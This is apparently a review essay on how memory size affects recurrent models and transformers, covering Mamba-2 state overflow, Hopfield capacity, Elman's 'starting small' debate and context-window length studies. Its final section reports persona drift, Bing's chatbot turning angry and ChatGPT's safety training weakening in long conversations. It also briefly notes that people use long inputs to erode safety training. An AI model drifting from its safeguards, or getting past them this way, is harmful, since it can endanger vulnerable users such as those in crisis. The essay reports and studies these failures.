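Engineers can't raise the state size of a trained Mamba-2 by changing a setting, because the shapes of the model's weights depend on the state size. *Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares models that had states of different sizes from the start, which is the closest available test of whether a larger memory can destabilise such a model.

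They first hid a five-digit number in a long stretch of repeated filler ("The grass is green. The sky is blue.") and asked for it at the end. According to the researchers, the published Mamba-2 models had trained on sequences of 8,000 tokens. All but the smallest found the number almost every time in texts up to that length. Beyond 16,000 tokens they did badly or failed completely, even when the number was near the end. This is odd, because a memory that fades with time should lose old items and keep recent ones. The models' prediction error also rose steeply on ordinary text, and the larger models extrapolated worse. The researchers describe the output as incoherent.

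The researchers found that some heads in the models had hardly learned to forget. In one layer, three of the first eight heads still held the first token at more than 99.7% of its strength after 8,000 tokens. They also fed a model with 370 million weights only line breaks and recorded its states. Past the training length, the mean and variance of some heads' states changed abruptly. In one such head, a few channels had reached extreme values by 20,000 tokens, while most stayed stable. Other kinds of text produced similar states.

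If too much retention causes the failure, removing old items should help, and the researchers tested this without retraining. In one version, they multiplied every retention factor by 0.9999 and weakened each new entry by a quarter. The extra factor alone reduces an item to 45% after 8,000 tokens and to 4% after 32,000. In another, they stored the state from some thousands of tokens back, faded it by as much as it had decayed since, and subtracted it from the current state. Because the state is a sum, this leaves exactly what the head would hold if it had read only the tokens since that point. Both versions reduced the errors on long texts, although the first made predictions on short texts worse. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between retention and failure, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the effect shrink.

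They also saw a 370-million-weight Mamba-2 lose the ability to forget as they trained it from scratch on sequences of only 512 tokens. Early in training, the model could find the number in texts longer than 512 tokens. As training continued, its accuracy rose on texts within that length and fell on longer ones, much as in the transformers that grew more closely fitted to their training length.

### A threshold that rises with the size of the state

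The researchers then trained models of several sizes on longer and longer sequences. They counted a model as having learned to forget if, on prompts of a million tokens, its prediction error never exceeded twice its maximum within the training length. Each size had a threshold. Models that trained on shorter sequences failed the test, and models that trained on longer ones passed. With the state size *S* in millions of numbers, the threshold in thousands of tokens was about

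T = 5.17·S − 4.47

The model with 130 million weights has a state of 4.8 million numbers, which gives a threshold of about 20,000 tokens. The 370-million model has a state of 12.9 million numbers, which gives 62,000. The line fits almost perfectly, but it is based on only a handful of models. The 780-million model, with 19.3 million numbers, should need about 95,000 tokens by this formula, but it extrapolated badly at training lengths below 128,000, and the team lacked the computing power to go further. For larger states, the true threshold may be above the line.

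A larger state also brought a large benefit once training was long enough. The greatest length at which a model could find the hidden number at least 95% of the time grew exponentially:

R = 4.76·(1.365^S − 1) − 0.74

again in thousands of tokens. This gives about 16,000 tokens for the 130-million model and 258,000 for the 370-million one, so a state 2.7 times as large reached about 16 times as far. With further training on long sequences, the 370-million model found the number almost perfectly in texts of 256,000 tokens, better than transformers of similar size. The task flatters it, though. The filler repeats, so a longer text contains hardly any more information to store, and nobody should expect the same model to recall details from a 256,000-token book.

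The main weakness of the comparison is that the researchers varied state size only together with model size. The 370-million-parameter model has a larger state than the 130-million-parameter one, but it also has twice as many layers, and either difference could affect how it learns to forget. RWKV-5 and RWKV-6, two families of recurrent models with smaller states, failed less severely, which fits the explanation, but they also differ from Mamba-2 in design. An experiment that changed only the number of rows in each head would test the explanation better.

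Even so, the result changes the worry about misfiring parts. The argument from the brain concerns a part that works well at the old memory size and fails at the new one, but these models had no earlier memory size for their parts to adapt to. They never learned to forget because their memory was so large that they could handle the training texts without forgetting.

### Repairing a model with states it has never met

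In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) give a more general explanation, which they call the unexplored states hypothesis. A recurrent model normally starts every training text with an empty state, so in training it reaches only the states that a short text can produce from that start. On a longer text it reaches new states, which it may not handle well. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also report that the published Mamba-2 models were trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, whereas Chen and colleagues give 8,000. If the lower figure is right, the models in *Stuffed Mamba* kept working up to about four times their training length before they failed.

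The researchers compared a model's prediction of the next token after the whole text with its prediction after only the recent part, to see which part of the text it relied on. Removing the first few tokens of a long text should barely change the prediction, but it greatly changed the prediction of a Mamba-2 with 1.3 billion weights. Tokens from thousands of places back were therefore disturbing the model's handling of recent text.

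They then tried giving the models a state that was not empty at the start of each text during a short period of further training. The four kinds of starting state came progressively closer to what a long text really produces:

- Random numbers helped the 370-million model slightly and did nothing for the two larger ones.
- Random numbers with the same mean and spread as real states worked for the 370- and 780-million models but not for the 1.3-billion one.
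- The final state from an unrelated text worked for all of them.
- The final state from the preceding part of the same text worked equally well.

Training for 100 steps with either of the last two methods, about 0.02% of the original training, kept predictions stable up to 32,000 tokens. After 500 steps, models originally trained on sequences of about 2,000 tokens could handle sequences of 128,000. The models could also use distant information. After further training with imitation states on 2,048-token sequences, a 780-million-parameter model found a hidden number in every test at 256,000 tokens.

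The interference arithmetic may explain why an unrelated text works so well. Its contents are noise for the new text, so a head that keeps everything makes errors in training, which restores the missing pressure to forget without long sequences. The two explanations are therefore largely compatible. They differ more on the exploding channels. Performance depended on whether the state kept changing past the training length, not on how large it was. In the unrepaired 130-million-parameter model, the spread of the numbers in the state nearly doubled between 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, but the repaired model had a larger state at almost every position and worked well.

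It is less clear whether such a short repair works at every length. Chen and colleagues also carried the state from one sequence to the next in training, across 12 sequences at a time, and still found a threshold. They tested up to a million tokens, while Buitrago Ruiz and Gu measured predictions only up to 128,000, so the repair may only move the failure to longer inputs.

Dropout helps Mamba-2, like transformers, handle texts longer than those it was trained on. Vasylenko and colleagues started from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which found every planted item at 8,000 tokens and none at 16,000. Ordinary further training on half a billion tokens changed neither figure. The same training with dropout in the right place raised the score at 16,000 tokens from 0% to 100%, and one version found 45% at 32,000. On the harder RULER tasks, the same models scored only 13 or 14 out of 100 at 16,000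 tokens, so they no longer failed completely but still couldn't do much with a long text.

### Overload in short texts

A state can also overflow on a text well within the training length, if the text contains more information than the model's way of storing it can handle. Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Overflow Prevention Enhances Long-Context Recurrent LLMs*, gave Falcon-Mamba, a recurrent model with 7 billion weights, between 15 and 160 arbitrary pairs of words and asked for the partner of one word. They padded every text to 1,200 tokens, so only the number of pairs varied. Accuracy was slightly above 80% with few pairs and fell as pairs were added, until the model could recall only a few of them. In small models that the researchers trained, a larger state delayed the decline but never prevented it.

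As a remedy, the researchers cut a long text into chunks of up to 3,000 tokens, ran the model on each chunk separately, and took the answer from the chunk on which the model was most certain. Scores on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, rose by 14% to 51% in four recurrent models. One of them, RecurrentGemma, is a hybrid that combines recurrent layers with attention layers. On one set of questions about texts of more than 8,000 tokens, Falcon-Mamba scored 18.4 with the whole text, 35.2 with the best chunk and 27.6 with a random chunk. The random chunk gave a better score than the whole text even though the questions were meant to require combining information from different places.

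Training probably limits these models more than the size of their state does. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) measured how many pairs small recurrent networks can recall when they are trained only on that task. Capacity grew in proportion to the size of the state, at about one pair for every 32 to 36 numbers in it, and hardly depended on how many weights the network had. From this they predicted that one layer of the size used in their language models could hold about 3,600 pairs. When they trained such layers on texts with 4,096 pairs, the two designs they tried recalled 3,442 and 3,018.

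Falcon-Mamba's state has 65,536 numbers per layer, so if the same ratio applied, a single layer could hold about 1,800 pairs, but the model could not keep track of even 160. Lindqvist and Orvieto suggest that training on ordinary text does little to teach a network recall, since only about 1.7% of the tokens in their sample were rare combinations that the network could copy from earlier in the text. When they gave recall more weight in the last fifth of training, it improved without a larger state, though general prediction became slightly worse. A model can thus have far more working memory than it uses, and enlarging the state would not by itself change that.

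### Sudden overload in Hopfield networks

In the recall experiments, accuracy declined smoothly as the number of pairs grew. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) lists this gradual loss as an advantage of such memories. The network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982 behaves quite differently. It has *N* simple neurons, each either on (+1) or off (−1). To store a pattern, the network strengthens the connection between every two neurons that have the same value in it and weakens the connection between every two that differ. If the network starts from a damaged copy of the pattern, the neurons repeatedly adjust to one another until they settle, ideally on the original.

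Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks*, showed that this works only up to about 0.14 random patterns per neuron. Later work usually gives the limit as 0.138, so a network of 1,000 neurons can store about 138 patterns. Recall gets only slightly worse with each added pattern until the limit is passed, when the network loses all its patterns at once, including the newest. *Weighted Patterns as a Tool for Improving the Hopfield Model* (2012) gives the example of a robot with such a memory, which would lose everything it had learned if it went even slightly over the limit.

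The interference is no worse than in Mamba-2. By the same arithmetic as before, the noise on each neuron at the limit is √0.138, or 0.37 of the signal, which flips only about 0.4% of the neurons at the first step. But the network feeds its output back into the next step. The wrong neurons weaken the signal for the others, so more of them flip, and above the limit the errors multiply until nothing of the pattern remains. A head in Mamba-2 reads its state once per token and doesn't feed the reading back into the same search, so its errors have less chance to build up.

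The collapse may also be less complete than the theory implies. Clark (2025), in *Transient dynamics of associative memory models*, studied how such networks behave over time, not just their end states. Above the limit, a network could still approach a stored pattern and stay near it for a while before drifting away, so reading the network's activity at the right moment could still recover the memory.

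The standard remedy is to make the network forget. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) describes how a small decay of older patterns keeps the load permanently below the limit. In 1986, Giorgio Parisi proposed instead keeping every connection within a fixed bound, so that new patterns gradually overwrite old ones. In his simulations the network never collapsed, but it could recall only the latest 0.04 patterns per neuron, less than a third of what a Hopfield network can store. *Forgetting leads to chaos in attractor networks* (2021) reports a similar loss, with a capacity about a fifth that of a comparable network that does not forget.

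Parisi's network also shows that enlarging part of a memory can make it worse. In Lepre's *Thermodynamics of Forgetting in a Bounded Hopfield Network* (2026), each new pattern changes a connection by 1/√N, which is 0.01 in a network of 10,000 neurons. Raising the bound on connection strength lets patterns survive longer but also increases the noise. The network can recall the most patterns when the bound is about 0.35, or 35 such steps. Above 0.755 it can recall none. Nothing in this network has adapted to an earlier bound, so the harm comes entirely from the balance between signal and noise, and anyone who knows the equations can calculate where it begins.

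### States that grow until the arithmetic fails

Newer recurrent designs forget more selectively. Before writing a new item, they look up what the state already holds under that item's key and remove it. Gated DeltaNet-2 (2026) makes this more flexible by using one direction to look up the old content and a slightly different one to remove it. *KDA+* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that this mismatch can break the model.

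Suppose the state is the pair (0, 1) and the key is (1, 0). The state holds nothing under this key, so there is nothing to remove. But if the network reads the state with a direction that leans slightly towards the second number, it gets 0.2 and subtracts that along the key. The state becomes (−0.2, 1), so an operation meant to erase has increased the state's squared size from 1 to 1.04. This can happen again on the next token, and if the directions line up, the gains multiply. Growth of 0.5% per token comes to a factor of about 750 million over 4,096 tokens, which a computer can still represent, and 10³⁶ over 16,600 tokens.

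The researchers trained such models on sequences of 64,000 tokens. Training failed with an arithmetic error in 3 of 8 runs from scratch and in 4 of 8 runs that continued from an existing model. Hybrids failed in 5 of their 8 runs and purely recurrent models in 2 of 8, though with so few runs the difference could be chance. In one failed run, the state overflowed at token 52,736. When the researchers replayed that text and blocked all writing after the first 64 tokens, the state kept growing, so erasing alone was enough to cause the failure.

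Some models that finished training were also unsound. In one, a number in the state had exceeded 3 × 10³⁶, about a hundredth of the largest value that standard 32-bit arithmetic can hold, while the prediction error looked normal. Replaying the failed run also showed that almost all the content of the state had collapsed into a single direction before the overflow, so most of its capacity was already useless. An engineer could have detected the trouble early by measuring the state, but would have had little warning from the prediction error alone.

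Zhang and colleagues fixed the fault by making the two directions match again, so erasing can never enlarge the state. New entries can still make it grow, but no faster than the square root of the text's length. In purely recurrent models with 1.6 billion weights, the change also raised the average RULER score at 128,000 tokens by 6.8 points.

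## How memory size during learning shapes what is learned

The Mamba-2 results suggest that the size of a learner's working memory during training can affect what it learns as well as how much it can hold afterwards. Some psychologists have argued that a small memory helps a learner.

### Arguments that a small memory helps

In 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed the "less is more" hypothesis, that children learn languages better than adults partly because they take in less at a time. People who start a language late tend to learn whole forms without breaking them into parts and use them where they don't belong, while young children more often leave out parts of a word. Newport suggested that children are better at working out what the separate parts mean.

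A toy example shows why remembering less could help. Suppose a new word has three parts, and the situation has three features that the word might express. A learner who remembers all the parts and features can match any combination of parts with any combination of features. There are seven combinations of each, which gives 49 possible matches. A child who catches one part and notices one feature has only one match to consider. That match will often be wrong, but correct matches will recur in other words and most wrong ones won't.

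Children differ from adults in more than memory, including the plasticity of their brains and the hours they spend on the language. Their success in learning it therefore doesn't show that a small memory is the cause.

Another psychologist, Yaakov Kareev, gave a statistical argument for small memories. People often judge whether two things go together, such as dark clouds and rain, from the few cases they can keep in mind. Correlations in small samples vary widely, and slightly more than half of them are stronger than the true one. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 and a person notices it only when the remembered cases show a correlation above 0.6. If the measurements are normally distributed, someone who remembers 7 cases will notice it about 42% of the time, and someone who remembers 28 will do so about 25% of the time. In a 1997 experiment by Kareev and two colleagues, people with a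 smaller memory capacity perceived correlations as stronger and made more accurate predictions.

In 2005 Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson objected that the argument counts the real correlations people detect but leaves out the ones they imagine. When two things are unrelated, a sample of 7 cases shows a correlation above 0.6 about 8% of the time, while a sample of 28 almost never does. Someone who remembers 28 cases can therefore use a lower threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, this person detects the true correlation about 89% of the time and imagines a false one about 6% of the time. Both rates are better than those of someone who remembers 7 cases and uses a threshold of 0.6.

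Kareev maintained that the small-sample effect is real, and in this example it is, as long as the threshold stays fixed. The example also shows how a part of the mind can be tuned to the old size of its memory. If a person's memory grew from 7 cases to 28 and the threshold stayed at 0.6, the person would miss more real correlations than before. Lowering the threshold would fix this without shrinking the memory again.

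### Elman's network with a growing memory

In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) reported the best-known evidence that a learner can benefit from a small memory. His small recurrent network read sentences one word at a time and predicted the next word. After each word, it copied 70 activations and used them as extra input for the following word, and this copy was its only memory of the sentence so far.

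The sentences came from an artificial language with about two dozen words. Verbs had to agree with their subjects in number, some verbs needed an object and others could not take one, and relative clauses could be nested. In a sentence such as "boys who girls who feed cats chase walk", the network has to predict that the final verb, "walk", is plural because its subject is "boys", seven words earlier.

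When Elman trained the network on the full language from the start, it failed. It sometimes made the main verb agree with a distant subject but got an easier, nearby subject and verb wrong, as in "the girl chase". He repeated the experiment with other starting weights, network designs and training settings, and the network failed again.

Elman then gave the network simple sentences first. It began with 10,000 sentences without relative clauses, and in each of four later phases he replaced another quarter of them with complex ones. The network went through each set five times. This time it learned the language and handled new sentences well. Its predictions scored 0.852 when compared with the actual frequencies of the next word, on a measure where 1 is perfect.

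Children, however, hear complex sentences from the beginning, while their memory grows. Elman therefore went back to the full language and restricted the network's memory instead. In the first phase he erased the copied activations after every third or fourth word. He then lengthened the interval to four or five words, five or six, and six or seven, and in the last phase he stopped erasing them. The first phase needed twelve passes through the sentences instead of five, but the network eventually performed as well as the one that had started with simple sentences.

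Elman argues that a short memory acts as a filter. A network that forgets everything after three or four words can learn from short sentences and fragments, while the rest is noise to it. It can learn to distinguish nouns from verbs, and singular from plural, without also having to track connections between distant words. Once the memory grows, these distinctions make complex sentences easier to learn. The successful network's activations separated singular from plural and clauses at different depths, whereas the failed network's were much less orderly.

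The order matters because such networks become harder to change as they learn. In Elman's network, each weight changes by

Δw = η · f′ · error · a

where η is a small constant, *a* is the activation of the unit that sends the signal, and f′ is the slope of the receiving unit's response curve. (For units inside the network, "error" is their share of the error in the prediction.) The slope is 0.25 when a unit's total input is 0 but only 0.018 when it is 4, so the same error then changes the weight about one fourteenth as much. Training tends to enlarge the weights and push units towards the flat ends of the curve. A network is therefore easiest to change when it has seen the fewest examples, and a wrong rule learned early can be hard to remove.

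Elman also acknowledged that starting small sometimes does harm. The function "exclusive or" is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network that sees the case where both are true only late in training typically learns plain "or", which fits the other three cases, and then cannot correct itself. Whether a restricted start helps or harms depends on whether the early examples support the right rule.

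### Why Rohde and Plaut found no benefit

In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* (1997), Douglas Rohde and David Plaut repeated the first half of the experiment, in which simple sentences come first, and got the opposite result. They used the same kind of network and a similar language, but made most versions of the language more like English by adding rules of meaning, such as that only dogs could bark. They varied how often these rules also applied between a noun and its relative clause.

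One group of networks saw the full language throughout, with 75% complex sentences. The other group began with simple sentences and moved on to the full language in stages. The researchers trained 20 networks on each schedule for each of six versions of the language, and every network made 26 passes through the material. Starting with the full language gave better results overall, and starting with simple sentences did not help in any version. The disadvantage of starting with simple sentences was larger when relative clauses followed the rules of meaning than when they didn't.

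Starting small helped only in an extreme case, where every sentence was complex and a relative clause contained no information about the noun before it, not even its number. When a clause does contain such information, it helps the network keep track of the noun. For example, a clause about barking implies that the noun was a dog. Rohde and Plaut argue that recurrent networks learn short connections first anyway, then use them to find longer ones, so the long ones don't need to be hidden during training.

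The two studies also differed in their starting weights, their measure of error, and their rule for changing the weights. According to Rohde and Plaut, Elman's starting weights lay between −0.001 and 0.001, while theirs lay between −1 and 1. If one of the remembered activations changes by 0.5, a weight of 0.001 passes on a change of only 0.0005. A network with weights this small begins with almost no usable memory, whatever its training schedule.

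When Rohde and Plaut switched to settings like Elman's, both schedules did poorly, with an error of 0.088 for the full language from the start and 0.107 for simple sentences first, compared with 0.0042 under their own settings. Poor settings may explain why Elman's network could not learn the full language, but they don't explain why it succeeded when it started small. According to *On the effect of curriculum learning with developmental data for grammar acquisition* (2023), Rohde and Plaut also suspected that earlier researchers had stopped training on complex sentences too soon.

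The longer study, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (Rohde and Plaut, 1999), tested a growing memory, which the 1997 experiments had not. It reports that neither simplified sentences nor a limited memory was necessary. Both hindered learning as the language became more like English.

So Elman's strong claim, that a network of this kind *has* to start small to learn such a language, looks wrong. It is still unclear whether a small memory can sometimes help. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) found a benefit in transformers whose memory of earlier words faded at about the human rate. But this memory stayed the same size throughout training, so the result supports using a small memory, not starting with a small one and enlarging it.

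Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025), in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, return to Elman's schedule with a language model whose memory limit relaxes during training. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) adds the reverse schedule, in which memory shrinks, because any benefit of growth should disappear when the order is reversed. A limited memory might also help by forcing a learner to group language into chunks that it can store and reuse, as *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?* (2025) describes.

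### The same books in seven window lengths

The networks in this dispute were tiny, and the question was whether they could learn a grammar at all. In August 2026, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi asked in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* what larger models learn when only the length of the training window differs. They suspected that a model trained with a longer window would rely more on the text in that window and store less in its weights.

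The researchers trained transformers with 20, 55, 259 and 750 million weights on Project Gutenberg books of at least 65,536 tokens. Each model read 10 billion tokens, in four passes through 2.5 billion. They divided the same text into windows of 512, 1,024 and so on up to 32,768 tokens. Each weight update used about a million tokens, which is 2,048 of the shortest windows or 32 of the longest. They trained each model from at least three random starts.

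They then tested the models on three kinds of task. The first was predicting ordinary text. The second was SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The third was answering multiple-choice questions without any source material.

On all three, performance improved as the training window grew, then declined. It was best at around 2,048 tokens for SuperGLUE and the multiple-choice questions, and at around 8,192 for text prediction. The pattern was similar at all four model sizes, so using a bigger network, up to 750 million weights, didn't remove the decline. The decline also appeared with two other ways of encoding position. For one of these, the researchers took models trained on 512-token windows and trained them further on longer ones, so lengthening the window in stages didn't prevent the decline either.

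Every version trained on the same number of tokens, so the versions with longer windows used more computing time. Training the model with 259 million weights took about 28 hours of processor time with the shortest window and 83 with the longest. With equal computing time, the longest windows would probably have done even worse.

An important limitation is that all the test texts were short. The multiple-choice questions averaged 65 tokens and the SuperGLUE items 135. In the prediction tests, the best window was 512 tokens for texts averaging 28 tokens, 2,048 for texts averaging 88 and 8,192 for texts averaging 504. Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that performance levels off or starts to fall once the window reaches 15 to 32 times the average length of the test texts. The rule rests on only five sets of tests, but the experiment found no single best window. A model trained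 with a 32,768-token window might well be the best at predicting page 80 of a novel.

Perhaps the models with long windows just had less practice with short texts. With a window of 512 tokens, about one prediction in eight has fewer than 65 tokens before it, compared with about one in 500 with a window of 32,768.

To test whether length alone explained the results, the researchers filled long windows with unrelated 512-token passages from different books, using the two smallest models. Prediction error then stayed nearly the same at every window length, so both the improvement and the decline required long stretches of connected text. Neither the number of tokens in a window nor the repeated passes through the books can explain the decline, because both were the same in this control.

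But the control does not rule out lack of practice as an explanation. In a window of unrelated passages, a new subject begins every 512 tokens, so the model must often predict text with little relevant material before it. A model reading one long novel seldom has to do this. If lack of practice is the cause, engineers could provide more practice by mixing short texts into the training data. General training data already contains many short documents, so the effect may be weaker in a model trained on more than long books.

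Uzunoglu and colleagues also discuss an earlier explanation for such a peak. Distant text contains useful information, but learning to use it takes data and network capacity, so a very long window may hurt more than it helps when either is scarce. If so, the best window should get longer with more training data. The experiment couldn't test this because every model read the same 10 billion tokens. Larger models trained on more varied text might therefore have a different best window, and they name larger scale as an important next step.

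### Why a longer window can leave less in the weights

Suppose a novel names the hero's home town on page 3 and again on page 60, and any of eight towns is equally likely. A model that still has page 3 in its window when it predicts the second mention can look the name up, so its weights don't need to store it. If page 3 has left the window, the model can predict the name reliably only if its weights hold it, which takes three bits of information.

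Uzunoglu and colleagues turned this idea into a proposition. Let τ stand for the source of the training texts, including the facts and patterns behind them, let *W* be the weights, and let I(W; τ) be the amount of information that the weights contain about τ. Consider all the models with a window of *k* tokens whose average error is at most ρ. Let Iₖ(ρ) be the least information in the weights with which such a model can stay within that error. For any longer window *m*, the proposition states that

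Iₘ(ρ) ≤ Iₖ(ρ)

The proof starts with any model that has the window *k* and stays within the permitted error. A model with the longer window *m* can use the same weights, discard the tokens the first model would not have seen, and make the same predictions. It then makes the same errors with the same information in its weights. So the least information a model needs in its weights to stay within the permitted error is no greater with window *m* than with window *k*.

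This proves that a model with a longer window can work with less information stored in its weights, but not that training will produce such a model. A network could have access to the whole window and still store as much in its weights as before. Experiments are needed to determine whether training favours looking information up in the window over storing it.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained very small models, with 0.3 to 7.5 million weights, on artificial puzzles and varied how many worked examples came before each puzzle. They then gave the models examples that consistently followed a wrong rule. Models trained with more examples per puzzle were misled more when the task was to transform strings of bits or letters, but the number of examples made little difference on two kinds of digit arithmetic.

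The researchers also measured the average size of the training gradient, which indicates how strongly each error pushes the weights to change. The average fell with more examples only on the bit and letter puzzles. The researchers take a smaller gradient as a sign of a simpler solution and conclude that models come to depend on the text they are given when using it is easier than learning the rule. Gradient size is an indirect measure of simplicity, but the arithmetic puzzles at least show that useful examples don't always make a model depend on them.

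### Fine-tuning with relevant and irrelevant documents

Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, open models from Alibaba with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, to separate the effect of a text's usefulness from the effect of its length. The training questions came from exams in law, health, economics and psychology. Each question followed eight one-sentence documents. In one version, the documents came from another subject, so a law question might follow eight sentences about health. In another, they came from the question's own subject and supported the correct answer. A third version mixed both kinds.

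The researchers then asked new questions with no documents, with supporting documents, and with documents that pointed to a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four subjects. In cells with an arrow, the first figure is for the model trained with irrelevant documents and the second is for the model trained with relevant ones.

| Qwen3 model | No documents, before fine-tuning | No documents | Supporting documents | Misleading documents |
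|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 23.4 | 28.6 → 23.2 | 47.7 → 73.8 | 25.6 → 8.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 39.7 | 40.6 → 37.0 | 68.5 → 79.6 | 32.2 → 17.7 |
| 4 billion | 50.0 | 54.4 → 49.1 | 81.2 → 87.8 | 39.0 → 22.3 |
| 8 billion | 57.9 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 84.1 → 89.7 | 41.5 → 23.5 |
| 14 billion | 63.5 | 64.7 → 58.4 | 86.3 → 89.8 | 43.0 → 28.5 |

Training with relevant documents made every model better at using supporting documents, but worse at answering without documents and much easier to mislead. Uzunoglu and colleagues call this dependence "context addiction". To test whether the models did worse only because the absence of documents confused them, the researchers put eight irrelevant documents before each test question. The models trained with relevant documents did no better than with no documents.

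The researchers conclude that these models stored less in their weights. This explanation fits the smallest model, which gained five points from training with irrelevant documents and nothing from training with relevant ones. It fits the largest model less well, because that model answered 63.5% of the questions before any fine-tuning and 58.4% after training with relevant documents, so it could no longer use some of what it already knew. The training may have overwritten that knowledge, or the model may have learned to look for answers in the text instead of recalling them.

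The greater trust in documents is also reasonable given the training, in which every relevant document supported the right answer. Including some misleading documents might have taught the models to be more careful.

The memory in this experiment was also very small. It always held eight sentences, usually 150 to 225 tokens in total. The experiment therefore shows what useful text does during training, and it is relevant to larger windows only because they usually contain more useful text.

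The misled models still gave coherent answers, so they hadn't broken down. But they had come to give more weight to their input, and more readily abandoned a correct answer because of what they had just read. That is closer to a change of character than the few points lost on tests without documents, which suggest only that a model knows less.

### From feed-forward layers to attention

A transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Earlier research links the feed-forward layers to facts stored in the weights, and attention to information taken from the text. If longer windows lead a model to store less in its weights, training should put relatively less pressure on the feed-forward layers.

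Uzunoglu and colleagues measured this pressure by dividing the average gradient in the feed-forward layers by the average gradient in the attention layers. In the models trained on books, the ratio fell by 0.04 to 0.05 with each doubling of the window, for a total drop of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the shortest window to the longest. In all 20 combinations of Qwen3 model and subject, the ratio was lower after fine-tuning with relevant documents than after fine-tuning on the questions alone.

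A gradient measures how strongly training pushes on a part of the model, but not what that part learns. The researchers also fine-tuned the three smallest Qwen3 models with relevant documents, updating either only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers. The attention-only models scored 2 to 9 points higher than the feed-forward-only models when given supporting documents, and 6 to 12 points lower when given misleading ones. Without documents, they scored 2 to 3 points lower, though this difference was statistically significant in only one of the three models.

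This is better evidence than the gradients because the researchers controlled which layers could learn. It shows that training the attention layers makes a model more dependent on the text it is given. It is weaker evidence that the feed-forward layers hold the missing knowledge, since the differences were small when the models had no documents.

### Short and long versions of Phi-3 and OLMo 3

Other organisations had released the largest models in the study in both short-window and long-window versions. Microsoft's Phi-3 models, with 3.8 and 14 billion weights, have versions with windows of 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, have versions with windows of 8,000 and 65,000 tokens. Uzunoglu and colleagues compared the versions on general knowledge, reasoning and multiple-choice questions, with and without worked examples in the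 prompt. The long-window version did significantly worse in 20 of 24 comparisons and did better in one.

These results show that the losses on short questions also occur in models far larger than those trained on the Gutenberg books, but they don't show the cause. In both families, the long-window version is the short-window model after further training, so the two versions were trained on different amounts and kinds of text. Methods of extending a window can also reduce accuracy on short texts by changing how a model represents position. In addition, the researchers took each answer from the text the model wrote, so a correct answer in the wrong form could lose points.

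A developer could isolate the effect of window length by training two copies of the short-window model on the same additional text, one in long windows and the other in short ones. If both copies used the same position settings and the long-window copy still did worse without supporting text, the length of the connected text would be a much more likely cause.

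## Long histories and changes of character

A language model takes its facts, tone and role from the text in its context window, which includes its own earlier replies. If a user writes something anguished and the model answers in the same tone, both messages become input for the next answer. Over many exchanges, a model can move away from its usual character this way, even though its weights don't change. Researchers call this persona drift.

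The content of the history causes the drift, and a larger window leaves room for more of it, mainly by allowing a conversation to continue after it has gone wrong. Most of the changes that researchers have measured appeared within a few dozen messages or a few thousand tokens, which would fit in a modest window.

### Long conversations in public chatbots

Microsoft encountered the problem in February 2023, when it released a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a first group of users. Some of the chatbot's replies were angry or fearful. Prakash (2023) recounts an exchange in which the chatbot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" after the user turned out to be a journalist.

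After a week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or answer in a tone the company hadn't intended. Microsoft explained that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the questions. The confusion becomes more likely as text accumulates, but the model can reflect a user's tone even in a short conversation if the user is hostile enough.

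Microsoft then limited chats to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, and cleared the context after each session. These measures addressed both causes, so they don't show which mattered more. By June 2023, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023), Microsoft allowed 30 exchanges, twice the length at which the trouble had first appeared. Length was therefore probably not the only cause, though Microsoft may have changed the model in the meantime.

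OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a more serious failure. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. The weights stay fixed, but the training loses influence on the answer relative to the accumulated text. People have also deliberately used long inputs to weaken the effect of safety training.

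OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer and more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported further gains in long test conversations, with safe responses improving by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Without the starting rates, it is hard to tell from these figures how often the model still fails. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

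Some of the improvement came from making more use of the history. OpenAI trained the model to connect warning signs scattered through a conversation, and it now also keeps short factual notes that carry such signs into later conversations. A question that looks ordinary on its own can be alarming given what the user wrote an hour earlier, and a model with a short memory would answer it. A longer memory can make a model safer if the model has been trained to use the added text.

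### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for persona drift in the activations of three open models with 27 to 70 billion weights. They first had each model play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. For each character they wrote five different instructions and asked 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. They discarded the answers that didn't fit the character and averaged the activations over the rest. They did the same for the model's ordinary replies. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two:

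v = (average for ordinary replies) − (average over the characters)

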